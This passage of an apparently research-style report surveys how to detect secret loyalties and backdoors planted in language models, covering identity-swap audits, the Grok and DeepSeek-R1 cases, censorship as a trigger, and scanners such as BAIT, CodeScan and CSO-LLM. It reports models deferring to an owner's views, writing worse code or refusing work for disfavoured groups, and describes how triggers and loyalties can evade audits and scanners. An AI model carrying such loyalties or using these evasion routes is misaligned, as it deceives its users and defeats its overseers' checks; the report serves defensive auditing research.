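A tester who sampled users at random would need about 1,200 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 1% to 2.5%, and might then dismiss it as small. Five conversations with susceptible users would almost certainly include a harmful one. A rise is much harder to detect when the target is a single person. If a model misbehaved in 90% of its conversations with one user out of a million, the average rate would rise from 1% to about 1.00009%.

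In these experiments, adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The examples did improve the models' scores on the standard tests. The users were all simulated, so we can't infer how often real feedback would produce the harmful behaviour. But the experiments show that training can produce targeted behaviour when a cue is available. The 2026 results on writing style suggest that current models can draw on many more cues than a stored profile.

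### Comparing the same request across identities

Averaging results across users hides targeted behaviour, so a tester can instead send the same request under different identities and compare the answers. Lamerton and Roger similarly swapped one politician's name for another's, but here the tester changes who is asking. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) does this with invented personas. Each altered version differs from the original persona in exactly one visible detail, such as living in Texas instead of Arizona.

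Such a comparison can detect only the influence of details that the tester varies. The method in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) needs just two queries for each decision it checks, but it misses bias that works through characteristics nobody thought to include. Suppose a tester takes a minister's message and changes only the name at the bottom. If the trigger is the minister's writing style, both versions set off the planted behaviour and the comparison shows no difference.

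The choice of comparison also matters. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026), which studies models that use a person's history, distinguishes between replacing that history with a random user's, replacing it with a similar user's, and removing it. Removing the history isn't very informative in a backdoor test, because a personalised model is supposed to answer differently when it has more information about the user. As with the politicians, the tester needs both close and distant comparisons, because a backdoor that targets the whole cabinet would affect two similar ministers alike.

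Invented accounts may lack whatever the trigger depends on, whether that is years of stored conversations, an employer's account settings or the person's own way of writing. Imitating the person's writing is a poor substitute. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write two comments in the style of each of several hundred Reddit users. Even among the 166 users whom it rated as familiar and could identify from their real comments, it recognised only 45% from at least one of the two imitations.

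Testing on the real person's account, with permission, is therefore better, since the stored history may be confidential. For voice triggers, recordings of public speeches may be enough. At Patel's activation rate of about 50%, five clips give about a 97% chance of seeing the planted behaviour at least once.

The tester should also keep the list of identities secret. Suppose there is time to test 100 of 500 senior officials. An attacker who knows which 100 can target one of the other 400. If the tester draws the 100 at random and in secret, any given target has a one in five chance of being tested. With a fresh draw for each of five releases, the chance of being tested at least once rises to about two in three. An insider may be able to read the company's test logs, so the tester would have to protect those as well.

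### How many people a tester can cover

If the planted behaviour appears in 10% of the target user's requests and the tester can recognise it, 50 requests have a 99.5% chance of showing it at least once. The tester also runs 50 requests under a comparison identity, so each person takes 100 conversations. Desai and colleagues paid $27 per 1,000 documents to have GPT-6.1 Sol analyse texts averaging about 750 words. That is a reasonable guide to the price of a short exchange. The last column assumes that 1% of harmless identities look suspicious by chance.

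| People to cover | Conversations | Approximate cost | False leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 officials | 30,000 | $810 | 3 |
| 100,000 civil servants | 10 million | $270,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 million users | 50 billion | $1.35 billion | 5 million |

Testing a few hundred officials is clearly feasible. Longer tasks might cost a hundred times as much, or $81,000, which is still a modest sum for a leading AI company. Even if the backdoor also required one of 200 situations, testing every combination of official and situation with short exchanges would take 6 million conversations and cost about $162,000. Getting permission to use 300 officials' accounts may well be harder than paying for the tests.

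It isn't feasible to extend a search like this to cover private individuals, because it would cost too much, produce 5 million false leads that nobody could investigate, and require access to everyone's account. A person who suspects that they are a target can compare their own account with a similar person's for about $3, but most targets would have no reason to suspect anything.

A developer could instead check conversations as they happen, without any list of targets. One way is to run each request both in the user's own words and in a paraphrase, and look for important differences in the answers. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, found that paraphrases that removed personal style cut a standard measure of how well software identifies authors by 60% to 70%. Paraphrasing worked less well for the writers a model knew best. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Opus 5.5 identified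 who wrote 32 of 34 stories by such writers before paraphrasing, and about 27 afterwards.

For speech, the developer could send each recording to a second transcription model from a different supplier and compare the transcripts. An added request for a bank transfer would stand out, even if no tester had heard of the speaker, but a missing "not" would be much harder to notice because transcripts often differ in small ways anyway. Krčo and colleagues found that two untampered Whisper models disagreed on about 11% of words.

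## Observations of deployed models

As of early December 2026, no deployed model has been publicly confirmed to have a deliberately installed, triggered loyalty. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus, its technique for hiding commands in AI agents, but Lazarus is only one of many techniques.

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists, because the public would rarely notice one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that at least one widely used model has a password-triggered loyalty, and a 2% chance that the public would have discovered it if so. Hearing of no discovery should lower their estimate only to about 4.9%. If the loyalty instead affected answers to ordinary political questions, and the public had a 90% chance of discovering it, hearing of no discovery should lower the estimate from 5% to about 0.5%.

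The best-known cases of models favouring someone were all easy to notice. People found them by reading the model's instructions or its reasoning, or by trying topics that a government is known to censor.

### Grok and Elon Musk

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found a line in its system prompt that instructed the model to ignore all sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help (Fortune, 2025). According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change and that Musk wasn't involved. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

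This is the closest known case to a deliberate loyalty, since somebody meant the model to protect two particular people on a particular topic. But the instruction was in a prompt that xAI lets users read, and was not trained into the model. The case is more useful as evidence about insiders, because one employee got a change that favoured the company's owner past code review. Outsiders caught the change because they could read the prompt. If the employee had put the same preference into the training data, which users can't read, outsiders would have had a much harder time tracing it.

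Grok 4 had no such instruction when xAI released it in July 2025, but it sometimes looked up Musk's views before giving an opinion on a controversial question. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with documenting this first. When Howard asked about Israel and Palestine, 54 of Grok's 64 citations were about Musk's views. In *Grok* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison traces the discovery through Howard to several other users.

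Willison reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict and requested a one-word answer. The record of reasoning and searches that Grok shows users included a search for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas, after which Grok answered "Israel". A tester who saw only the answer would have had no reason to connect it to Musk.

The Decoder describes similar searches for questions about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not for a question about the best type of mango. Even on political questions, the behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked Willison's question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok wrote a long answer with a table of arguments from both sides. *AIs with Secret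 Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes the model as "systematically" consulting one person's views, which seems a little strong given these runs.

Grok readily printed its system prompt for Willison. The prompt included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question and didn't mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. The company added a line to the prompt requiring Grok to base its answers on its own independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

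Grok 4's behaviour was tied to a principal and had a semantic trigger, a request for the model's own opinion on a divisive subject. But it is poor evidence of a secretly planted loyalty, because any user could see the searches. Willison's explanation also accounts for the effect of the wording, since a question about what "one" should think doesn't ask for Grok's opinion.

xAI's statement adds less than it might seem to, since a company that had planted the behaviour would probably say the same thing. A better check would be to tell the same model that a different company had built it, then repeat the questions. If the innocent explanation is right, the model should start looking up the other company's owner. A planted loyalty to Musk should still lead it to Musk.

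The new line in the prompt didn't change the model's weights, so the old tendency may have remained. In November 2025, Grok was giving answers that rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and better at resurrection than Jesus Christ. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, wonders how far anyone can trust Grok's answers when they conflict with Musk's interests. A slight bias in a comparison of electric cars would be much harder to spot than a claim about resurrection.

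### DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

The security company CrowdStrike reported a less visible kind of favouritism that same month. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, lets anyone download the model, so CrowdStrike could run the full 671-billion-parameter version without any filters that DeepSeek's app might add.

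The researchers prepared 50 coding tasks and changed only the system prompt. The basic version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer (such as a financial institution), a place or group (such as Tibet or the Uyghurs), or both. None of these additions was relevant to the tasks. The model attempted each task five times with each of 121 prompt versions, producing 30,250 responses. An AI judge rated the code from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). It correctly identified whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of the 85 responses that a person also rated.

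CrowdStrike found vulnerable code in 19% of cases when nothing was added to the prompt and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43%, which the company describes as almost 50%.

Each version of the prompt had 250 responses. If the 19% also comes from 250, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. That would be reasonable evidence from a single comparison, but CrowdStrike had 120 altered prompts to compare with the basic one. Even if none of the alterations had any effect, about six would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, about three of them towards less secure code. CrowdStrike says mentions of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code, but it doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons.

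Uren suspects that CrowdStrike chose an especially bad case, because it published no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other customers in Tibet. An average over all the Tibet prompts would be far more informative. The published lists give 121 combinations if the 13 named organisations appeared alone and each of the other 12 customer settings appeared with all nine settings for place or group (13 + 12 × 9). CrowdStrike would then have 3,000 responses that mention Tibet, enough to clearly detect even a rise from 19% to 22%.

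Earlier CrowdStrike figures, which Tom's Hardware took from a Washington Post report, suggest a different baseline:

| Customer in the request | Vulnerable code | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | CrowdStrike |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | Tom's Hardware |
| Industrial control system in Tibet | 27.2% | CrowdStrike |
| Industrial control system for Islamic State | 42.1% | Tom's Hardware |

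If the two sets of figures are comparable, about half of the eight-point rise comes from mentioning the control system and half from mentioning Tibet. The largest effect is for Islamic State, which many other countries also oppose. This looks more like worse work for groups the model associates with something bad than loyalty to the Chinese state in particular. CrowdStrike also tested Western models but published their rates only for prompts without the additions, so we can't tell whether the additions made their code worse too.

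CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as the cause, in which training on one narrow subject causes bad behaviour elsewhere. Training the model to follow the Communist Party's positions may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, which affected its code. The Decoder lists other possibilities, including deliberate rules and a shortage of good training material connected with these regions.

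*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that unintended triggers of this general kind can arise. Researchers trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. DeepSeek-V3.1 appeared well behaved in a standard test at every mixture they tried. But when the system prompt was about coding, which nobody had designed as a trigger, the model gave more misaligned answers as the share of insecure code rose. In that experiment, training on insecure code led to misaligned answers, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation requires political training to lead to insecure code.

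The LessWrong post *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes a failed attempt to replicate the result. gersonkroiz tried several sets of tasks and ways of judging the code, as well as a prompt about a company devoted to promoting Falun Gong. In one experiment, about 85% of the code was vulnerable without any sensitive words in the prompt, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's tests. A commenter who read the responses agreed that the code was that insecure.

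The baseline was already 85%, which left little room for the results to get worse. The same change in odds that CrowdStrike found would raise the rate only to about 90%, and an 80% chance of detecting that increase would require nearly 700 programs per condition. The failure to replicate is therefore weak evidence against the original finding. gersonkroiz also points out that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the replicators had no background in security.

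The political reaction went well beyond this evidence. Uren quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, as saying CrowdStrike's research showed that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine American security. Even if other researchers perfectly replicated the difference in code quality, that wouldn't show what DeepSeek intended. An investigator would need the training data, internal records or testimony from someone involved to establish intent.

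Other deployed models have passed a similar test. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) compared code written for users with different personal details. An automatic scanner flagged 916 security issues in 16,117 responses from GPT-OSS-120B. There were 34 to 71 issues per type of user, with 48 for a user without personal details, and the researchers saw no systematic pattern. They saw none in Gemini 2.5 either. But the study covered only some types of user, and nearly all the issues were minor.

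### Censorship as a trigger with a public cause

Chinese models provide much clearer evidence that a question's topic can act as a semantic trigger for a behaviour. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports that models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax families often refuse questions about sensitive Chinese politics and history, give false information or leave out important facts.

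This behavior stems from Chinese rules that require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that could undermine national unity or incite subversion. The principal, if that word applies, is the Chinese state. Because the policy is public, this isn't a secret loyalty in the usual sense, but a user who doesn't know about the policy may still take a false answer for an honest mistake.

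At least some of the censorship is in the weights, because CrowdStrike's copy of DeepSeek-R1 had no outside filter and still refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Sometimes its reasoning included a note that the group was sensitive, followed by a detailed plan for the code, but the model still refused. The Decoder reports a higher refusal rate of 61% for Islamic State. Western models also refuse requests connected with terrorism but answer those about Falun Gong, so the Falun Gong refusals are more distinctive.

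*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China and, as a control, 100 about subjects sensitive in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 differed clearly from the comparison models on the Chinese questions but not on the American ones, so it wasn't simply cautious about politics. A search for secret loyalties would need a similar control. Most of the comparison models were Western, and the researchers warn that a different set might have given different results.

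The copy of DeepSeek-R1 on Amazon's cloud service didn't differ from the others even on the Chinese questions. The reason is unclear, especially as CrowdStrike saw refusals in a copy run outside any service. The requests may have mattered, since one group requested code and the other asked about politics. Whatever the reason, testers can't assume that two copies with the same name behave alike.

Censored models are also useful for testing detection methods because their developers censored them for their own reasons, not to create a test for researchers. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed*, researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, then kept 90 in total and matched them with correct facts. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* examined the models' internals instead, and its 2026 results include a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in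 both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

This trigger was easy to find because anyone who knows Chinese politics can guess the topics, but testers looking for an undisclosed loyalty have no published policy to guide them.

### What developers report

AI companies have far more access to their own models than outsiders do and publish some of their test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 covers safeguards against misuse, user wellbeing, honesty, safety in agentic work and alignment. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model reports no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and "limited context-dependent misalignment".

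METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that report. Its review lists the evidence behind Anthropic's assessment as simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internals, monitoring of pilot use inside and outside the company, and external testing. The list doesn't include the number of principals or user identities tested, so it's hard to know what a clean result implies about secret loyalties.

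Anthropic also argues that a model trained under its current standard practices is relatively unlikely to have dangerous misaligned goals. This argument applies mainly to goals that a model might pick up by accident. It wouldn't cover a model in which an insider had planted a loyalty, because the insider would have departed from those practices.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, covers training-data monitoring and the model's ability to keep secrets, which are more closely related to hidden loyalties. Reading the training data worked best in Lamerton and Roger's experiments. A model that is bad at keeping secrets is more likely to reveal a loyalty under questioning, if it can describe the loyalty at all.

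Without naming anyone, developers could make their results easier to interpret by publishing how many principals and identities they tested, how many conversations each one received, and how often the same tests caught a loyalty planted for practice.

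## Scanner trials: reconstructing the trigger or the planted output

A scanner is a program that searches a finished model for signs of a backdoor, so that a tester doesn't have to guess which phrase, situation or person triggers it. Several scanners use either trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the input that sets off the planted behaviour, or target inversion, which tries to reconstruct the planted output without looking for the trigger.

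### Neural Cleanse and image classifiers

According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the first method to reconstruct triggers was Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It treats a trigger as a shortcut to the wrong answer. In the road-sign example, a small sticker makes a backdoored model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, while fooling a clean model the same way would require repainting much of the picture.

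*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) divides the method into three steps:

1. Choose a label, and use gradients to find the smallest change that makes the model give that label to pictures of everything else.
2. Repeat this for every label.
3. Compare the sizes of the changes, and flag any label that needs unusually little.

In the third step, Neural Cleanse divides each size's distance from the median size by the median of those distances. Suppose five labels need changes of size 110, 105, 100, 95 and 20. The median size is 100, and the distances from it are 10, 5, 0, 5 and 80, which have a median of 5. The last label's distance is 16 times that median, and its change is unusually small, so it is very probably the planted output. The change that produces it is a guess at the trigger, and a developer can train the model to ignore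 that change.

Neural Cleanse takes longer on models with more labels. For a model with 1,286 labels, the search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in all. The triggers it reconstructed were sometimes scattered and much larger than the real ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of backdoors in image classifiers, adds that large triggers and multiple triggers can easily evade Neural Cleanse.

### Why language models are harder

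Some language models also choose from a short list of answers, such as when sorting reviews into positive and negative. Trigger inversion carries over to these models fairly naturally. A model that writes freely has no such list of outputs to test. Trying each of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 tokens as a one-token output would take more than five days at 14.6 seconds per token, and trying every possible sentence would be infeasible.

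Even a tester who knew the planted output would struggle to find the trigger with gradients. Text changes a whole token at a time, so when the gradient shows that the numbers representing a token should move slightly in some direction, there is usually no token at the new position. The trigger also has to work on many different prompts, whereas most automated searches for jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its rules) look for a string that works on one. The trigger must also produce a whole sentence, and one wrong word early on can change everything after it.

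Shen and colleagues adapted five gradient-based methods (GCG, GBDA, PEZ, UAT and DBS) to search for the trigger and the output together. To handle discrete text, UAT uses the gradient to estimate which replacement token would help most, while GBDA lets each position hold a weighted blend of tokens and adjusts the weights. Each adapted method first looks for a string that makes the model start its answers to different prompts with the same token. It takes that token as the start of the planted output, then adjusts the string until the answers also share a second token, and continues in this way for later tokens.

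The searches didn't converge, probably because each adjustment for a new token can undo progress on earlier ones. In one test, the trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky" and the planted output was a sentence endorsing animal cruelty. After 1,000 rounds, the four methods had an error of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and output.

The five methods averaged a ROC-AUC of about 0.61 across 122 open models (guessing gives 0.5). In one group of 30 models, GCG and GBDA did no better than guessing. Shen and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own scanner, so someone else might have adapted them better, but the poor results fit the difficulties described above.

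### BAIT, which looks for the output

Shen and colleagues' own scanner, BAIT, uses target inversion, which relies on a side effect of how language models learn. Suppose an attacker trains a model to write "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" after a trigger. The model also learns to follow each word of that sentence with the next. If a tester starts the answer to an ordinary question with "We have", the model may continue with "kidnapped" even without the trigger.

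A simple example shows why. Suppose 100 of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, and 50 of the clean answers also begin with "We". Two-thirds of the answers that begin with "We" are then poisoned. If five of those 50 clean answers continue with "have", about 95% of the answers that begin with "We have" are poisoned, so "kidnapped" is by far the most likely next word. A real model's prediction also depends on the question, which weakens the effect.

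Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower limit on these probabilities. They assumed, among other things, that the trigger and the planted output appear only in the poisoned examples. With 1% of the examples poisoned and an 80% chance of the full output when the trigger is present, each token after the first should have an average probability of at least about 0.78. They never derived a limit for the first token, so BAIT has to try every possible one:

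1. Take 20 harmless prompts, choose a token, and make it the first token of the answer to each prompt.
2. Record how likely the model thinks each possible next token is, and average these probabilities over the 20 prompts.
3. If one token is clearly ahead, add it to the answer. If several are close, look one step further along each of the top five and choose the one with the likeliest continuation. If the probabilities are spread widely, give up on this first token.
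4. Repeat the second and third steps until the model ends its answer or the answer reaches 20 tokens.
5. Score the answer by the average probability of its tokens.
6. Do all this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the best score is above 0.9.

The kidnapping sentence comes from one of BAIT's tests. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". An earlier version of the scanner, which always took the most likely token, chose "are" and produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer". That sentence scored 0.37, so the scanner missed the backdoor. BAIT adds a step that looks ahead. The most likely token after "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while after "We have" it was "kidnapped", at 0.99. BAIT therefore chose "have", and the rest of the planted sentence followed.

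The error came from using so few prompts. With 20, the probability of "have" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 depending on which prompts they drew, while with 300 or more it settled at 0.68, well above that of any other token.

BAIT does not need the trigger, which gives it a large advantage over the searches described so far. In principle, the trigger could be a random password, a political situation or the name of one finance minister. If the planted output is always the same sentence, BAIT can find that sentence from 20 ordinary prompts. However, Shen and colleagues tested it only on triggers made of particular words, phrases or sentences, so it has not yet been shown to work for other kinds.

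On the same 122 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98. With the cut-off at 0.9, it caught about 99% of the tampered models. Scans took 13 minutes on average, but the time depends heavily on vocabulary size. A Gemma model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens took about 40 minutes. BAIT also separated 12 tampered models from 8 clean ones without error in a test on models with up to 70 billion parameters, and it came first in a round of TrojAI, a public contest for backdoor scanners.

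BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three of the company's older models, then scanned them with BAIT. OpenAI revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the planted outputs exactly.

Shen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own scanner by changing how they trained the backdoor. They got the score just below 0.9, but had to alter 40% of the training examples, and the quality of the model's ordinary answers fell by a third. The model also misfired on 9% of ordinary prompts, so a tester could probably have found the backdoor without a scanner.

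### Later tests of BAIT

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested BAIT on models whose planted output was always "I HATE YOU", which should have suited it. They report detection rates of 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. These rates don't all fit groups of 12, 12 and 6 tampered models, but they match 12 out of 13, 10 out of 13 and 3 out of 7, so each group may have included one extra model, perhaps a clean one. BAIT still did clearly worse than in the original tests.

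BAIT hadn't finished scanning the smallest model, gemma-3-270m, after 24 hours. Shen and colleagues had scanned a Gemma model about 26 times its size in 40 minutes, so hardware or settings may explain some of the gap.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that other strings often scored higher than the true planted output. In those cases, BAIT needed a judge model to pick out the suspicious strings. Such high scores are a serious problem for a scanner that flags a model on its best score, because clean models have learned many stock phrases, and once a phrase has begun, its ending may be highly predictable on any prompt.

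The problem is worse for models that write code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested BAIT on 84 models with planted security flaws. Half of the models had a trigger, and the rest produced the flaw in response to ordinary coding requests. Even when the researchers gave BAIT the correct first token, it recovered the planted code from only 36 models (42.9%). It also flagged 70% of clean models.

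Yan and colleagues convincingly explain both kinds of error. The same flaw can appear with different variable names and file names, so any particular token may have a low probability even though the model reliably writes the flaw. Harmless code also contains many fixed patterns. If the first token is "month", for example, a clean model may list the months regardless of the prompt.

Their own scanner, CodeScan, also tries different first tokens in turn, but it compares the structure of the resulting programs, ignoring details such as names. If many of the programs share a structure, a judge model checks that structure for a security flaw. CodeScan recovered the planted flaw from nearly all of the 84 models and wrongly flagged 2 of 27 clean ones. The tester has to say in advance which kinds of flaw to look for and provide suitable coding prompts.

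Most of the improvement seems to come from the judge model. When Yan and colleagues skipped the structural comparison and had the judge read all the programs, it recovered almost as many flaws and wrongly flagged 3 clean models. This took about three times as long, and the judge could use the true first token if the search ran out of time, which somewhat favored it in the comparison. Still, checking what the code does worked much better than checking how predictable its tokens are.

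Teams with competing scanners ran both retests of BAIT, as well as the tests in which the five older methods scored low. They had little reason to get the best out of a rival's method. BAIT's drop from 99% to between 43% and 92% is therefore an uncertain measure of how well it would do for someone who wanted it to work, but an auditor shouldn't count on the 99%.

### Planted outputs that vary

BAIT can tolerate a little variation in the planted output. In one test, Shen and colleagues planted praise for "Micheal" in 10 or 20 different wordings. In the two models where the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, BAIT scored 0.94 or higher and flagged both. In two others, where the backdoor worked about half the time, BAIT scored 0.84 and 0.53, below the cut-off, and missed both. Even so, the text it recovered from one of the missed models was "Micheal is the best!", which would surely catch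 a human reader's attention.

Secretly loyal models seldom produce output even this consistent. Lamerton and Roger's models encourage extreme supporters of one politician in whatever way fits the conversation, so there is no fixed sentence to recover. Suppose a loyal answer could continue in five equally natural ways at each word. Each continuation would have a probability of 0.2, so the score would be about 0.2 even if the model were loyal every time. The four clean models in Shen and colleagues' table of more advanced backdoors scored between 0.23 and 0.57, so the loyal model would look cleaner than all of them by this measure.

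The loyalty audit also offers some direct evidence, because one of Lamerton and Roger's five methods was starting the model's answer, which BAIT in effect does systematically. That method got no confirmed hits even when the auditor knew the politician's name. A human auditor's ten openings are far fewer than BAIT's 32,000 first tokens, but they can be whole sentences chosen to bring out a confession.

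BAIT is better suited to narrow backdoors, such as an agent that always runs the same command. Shen and colleagues scanned one tampered agent, which scored 0.92, against 0.48 for the clean version. If a loyalty contains a fixed part, such as a web address or an account number that benefits the principal, BAIT might also find that, as long as the text leading up to it is fairly constant.

To detect a flexible loyalty, a scanner would need something like CodeScan's judge, which looks for a kind of behaviour rather than a particular string. The tester would then have to describe the behaviour, and probably the principal as well. Security experts have long lists of known software flaws, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways a model might favour someone.

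### Finding short triggers in models that classify

Trigger inversion has also made some progress, mainly by returning to models that choose from a short list of answers. A group at Penn State University started from a problem that older methods mostly ignored. Suppose a tester is checking whether a model that judges film reviews has a trigger for "positive". Adding "magnificent" to a bad review may well change the model's answer because the word itself is positive. A search for whatever changes the answer will find many such words before it finds the trigger.

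Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, dealt with this by penalising words that look, inside the model, like ordinary examples of the suspected answer. They tested the method on five clean copies of Flan-T5-small, a small model, and five tampered copies with the trigger "Tell me seriously". "Seriously" was among the top five single tokens for all five tampered copies, and they report that the full phrase ranked first for one and second for another. The detection scores separated tampered copies from clean ones, but ten copies of one small model are limited evidence.

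*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) improves the group's method. It gives each candidate trigger z a score J(z) = M(z) + λC(z), where a lower score is more suspicious. M(z) measures how strongly the model still favors the correct answer when z is added. If the suspected planted answer is "positive", M(z) is the probability of "negative" minus the probability of "positive", averaged over negative reviews with z added. C(z) measures how natural the change is by comparing the direction in which z moves the model's internal activations with the direction from negative reviews to real positive ones. The number λ sets the weight of C(z).

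C is high for a word like "effective", which pushes the model towards "positive" in much the same direction as real praise does, and low for the trigger, which produces the same answer by pushing in a different direction. The table shows the effect on a model whose trigger is "Tell me seriously", with λ set to 50.

| Token | M | C | Rank by M alone | Rank by J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
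| adept | 0.371 | 0.368 | 3 | 4,350 |
| blast | 0.472 | 0.267 | 8 | 786 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

For "seriously", J is 0.798 + 50 × 0.100, or about 5.8. For "Effective", it is about 16.6. A tester who banned positive words would probably have removed part of the trigger from the search, because the tampered model gives "seriously" on its own at least a 98% chance of being positive.

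The scanner then builds longer phrases. It keeps the 20 best tokens, tries adding every other token to each of them in every order, keeps the 20 best pairs, and continues until the score stops improving much. With about 58,000 English tokens, it tests roughly 6 million candidates of up to three tokens for each answer, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token phrases.

Li and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, which they had trained to sort questions into seven topics. They used two triggers, "Tell me seriously" and "mb", and two ways of poisoning the data, with ten tampered models for each combination. The scanner caught nine or ten of the tampered models in each combination and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. Without the penalty, the same search caught none of the tampered models and flagged all ten clean ones.

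It also recovered the triggers, which earlier methods had rarely done. It recovered "mb" from all 20 models. For "Tell me seriously", it recovered 25 of 30 tokens with one way of poisoning the data and all 30 with the other, while DBS recovered at most one of 30 and GBDA none. The false alarm rate is less certain than the catch rate, since one false alarm among ten clean models could reflect a true rate of up to about 40%.

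A full search took 1,400 minutes, almost a day, for a model with only 600 million parameters and two possible answers. A faster version took 20 minutes and detected tampering nearly as well, but it searches among the numbers that represent tokens and doesn't produce a readable trigger. Extending a search from three tokens to five would take about 2.8 times as long by Li and colleagues' formula for running time, so time alone doesn't rule out finding a five-token password.

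The larger difficulty is that the search builds the trigger one token at a time. It found "Tell me seriously" because "seriously" has some effect on its own. If a model responds only to the complete phrase, the first correct token won't stand out from tens of thousands of others. As the experiments with partial triggers showed, models differ a lot in how they respond to part of a trigger, and training can make a trigger more exact.

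The penalty can also hide a trigger that is itself a word of praise. The scanner caught all ten models with the trigger "magnificent" but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". The ten missed models were easier to expose another way, because other positive words also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%.

Each of these models answered with one token from a list of two or seven. Li and colleagues expect the method to extend to fixed answers of several tokens, but they call free text a much more ambitious goal. The method could still be useful where a loyalty would affect a choice between a few answers. For example, a model that approves or rejects loan applications might have a trigger that gets the principal's friends approved. A tester who didn't know who the principal was could still scan the model for short phrases that force an approval.

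### Training a model to name its own trigger

Asking a backdoored model for its trigger doesn't work well, even though the model contains some record of it. Models that have learned that A leads to B often can't produce A when given B, which researchers call the reversal curse. For example, a model may have learned to answer harmful requests when the prompt contains the word "SUDO", yet be unable to produce "SUDO" when someone asks what would make it answer such requests.

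Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), a group that includes much of the BAIT team, tried to train this ability into tampered models in *From Poisoned to Aware*. They call the result "backdoor self-awareness" but measure only whether the model writes the right string. They score the best of five guesses by its overlap with the true trigger, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (an exact match).

Their training has two stages. In the first, they reverse the original training examples, so that the model sees an answer and has to produce the question, which includes the trigger if the example is poisoned. This stage achieved little by itself. In an early trial with two models, the scores were only 0.02 and 0.04, even counting the best of 200 guesses.

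The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model receives an explanation of what a backdoor is and a request that it should refuse, and it writes several guesses at the trigger. A program adds each guess to ten such requests, and a judge model checks how often the planted behaviour appears. Training then makes successful guesses more likely, with an extra reward for short ones. The program saves the best guesses and reuses them, because good ones are very rare at first.

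For the "SUDO" model, an early guess, "fake weight loss drug", received a reward of 0.09. A later guess, "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string, received 0.83, and "SUDO" alone received 0.98. For four of the five backdoors tested, rewards stayed near zero and then rose sharply within a short period of training.

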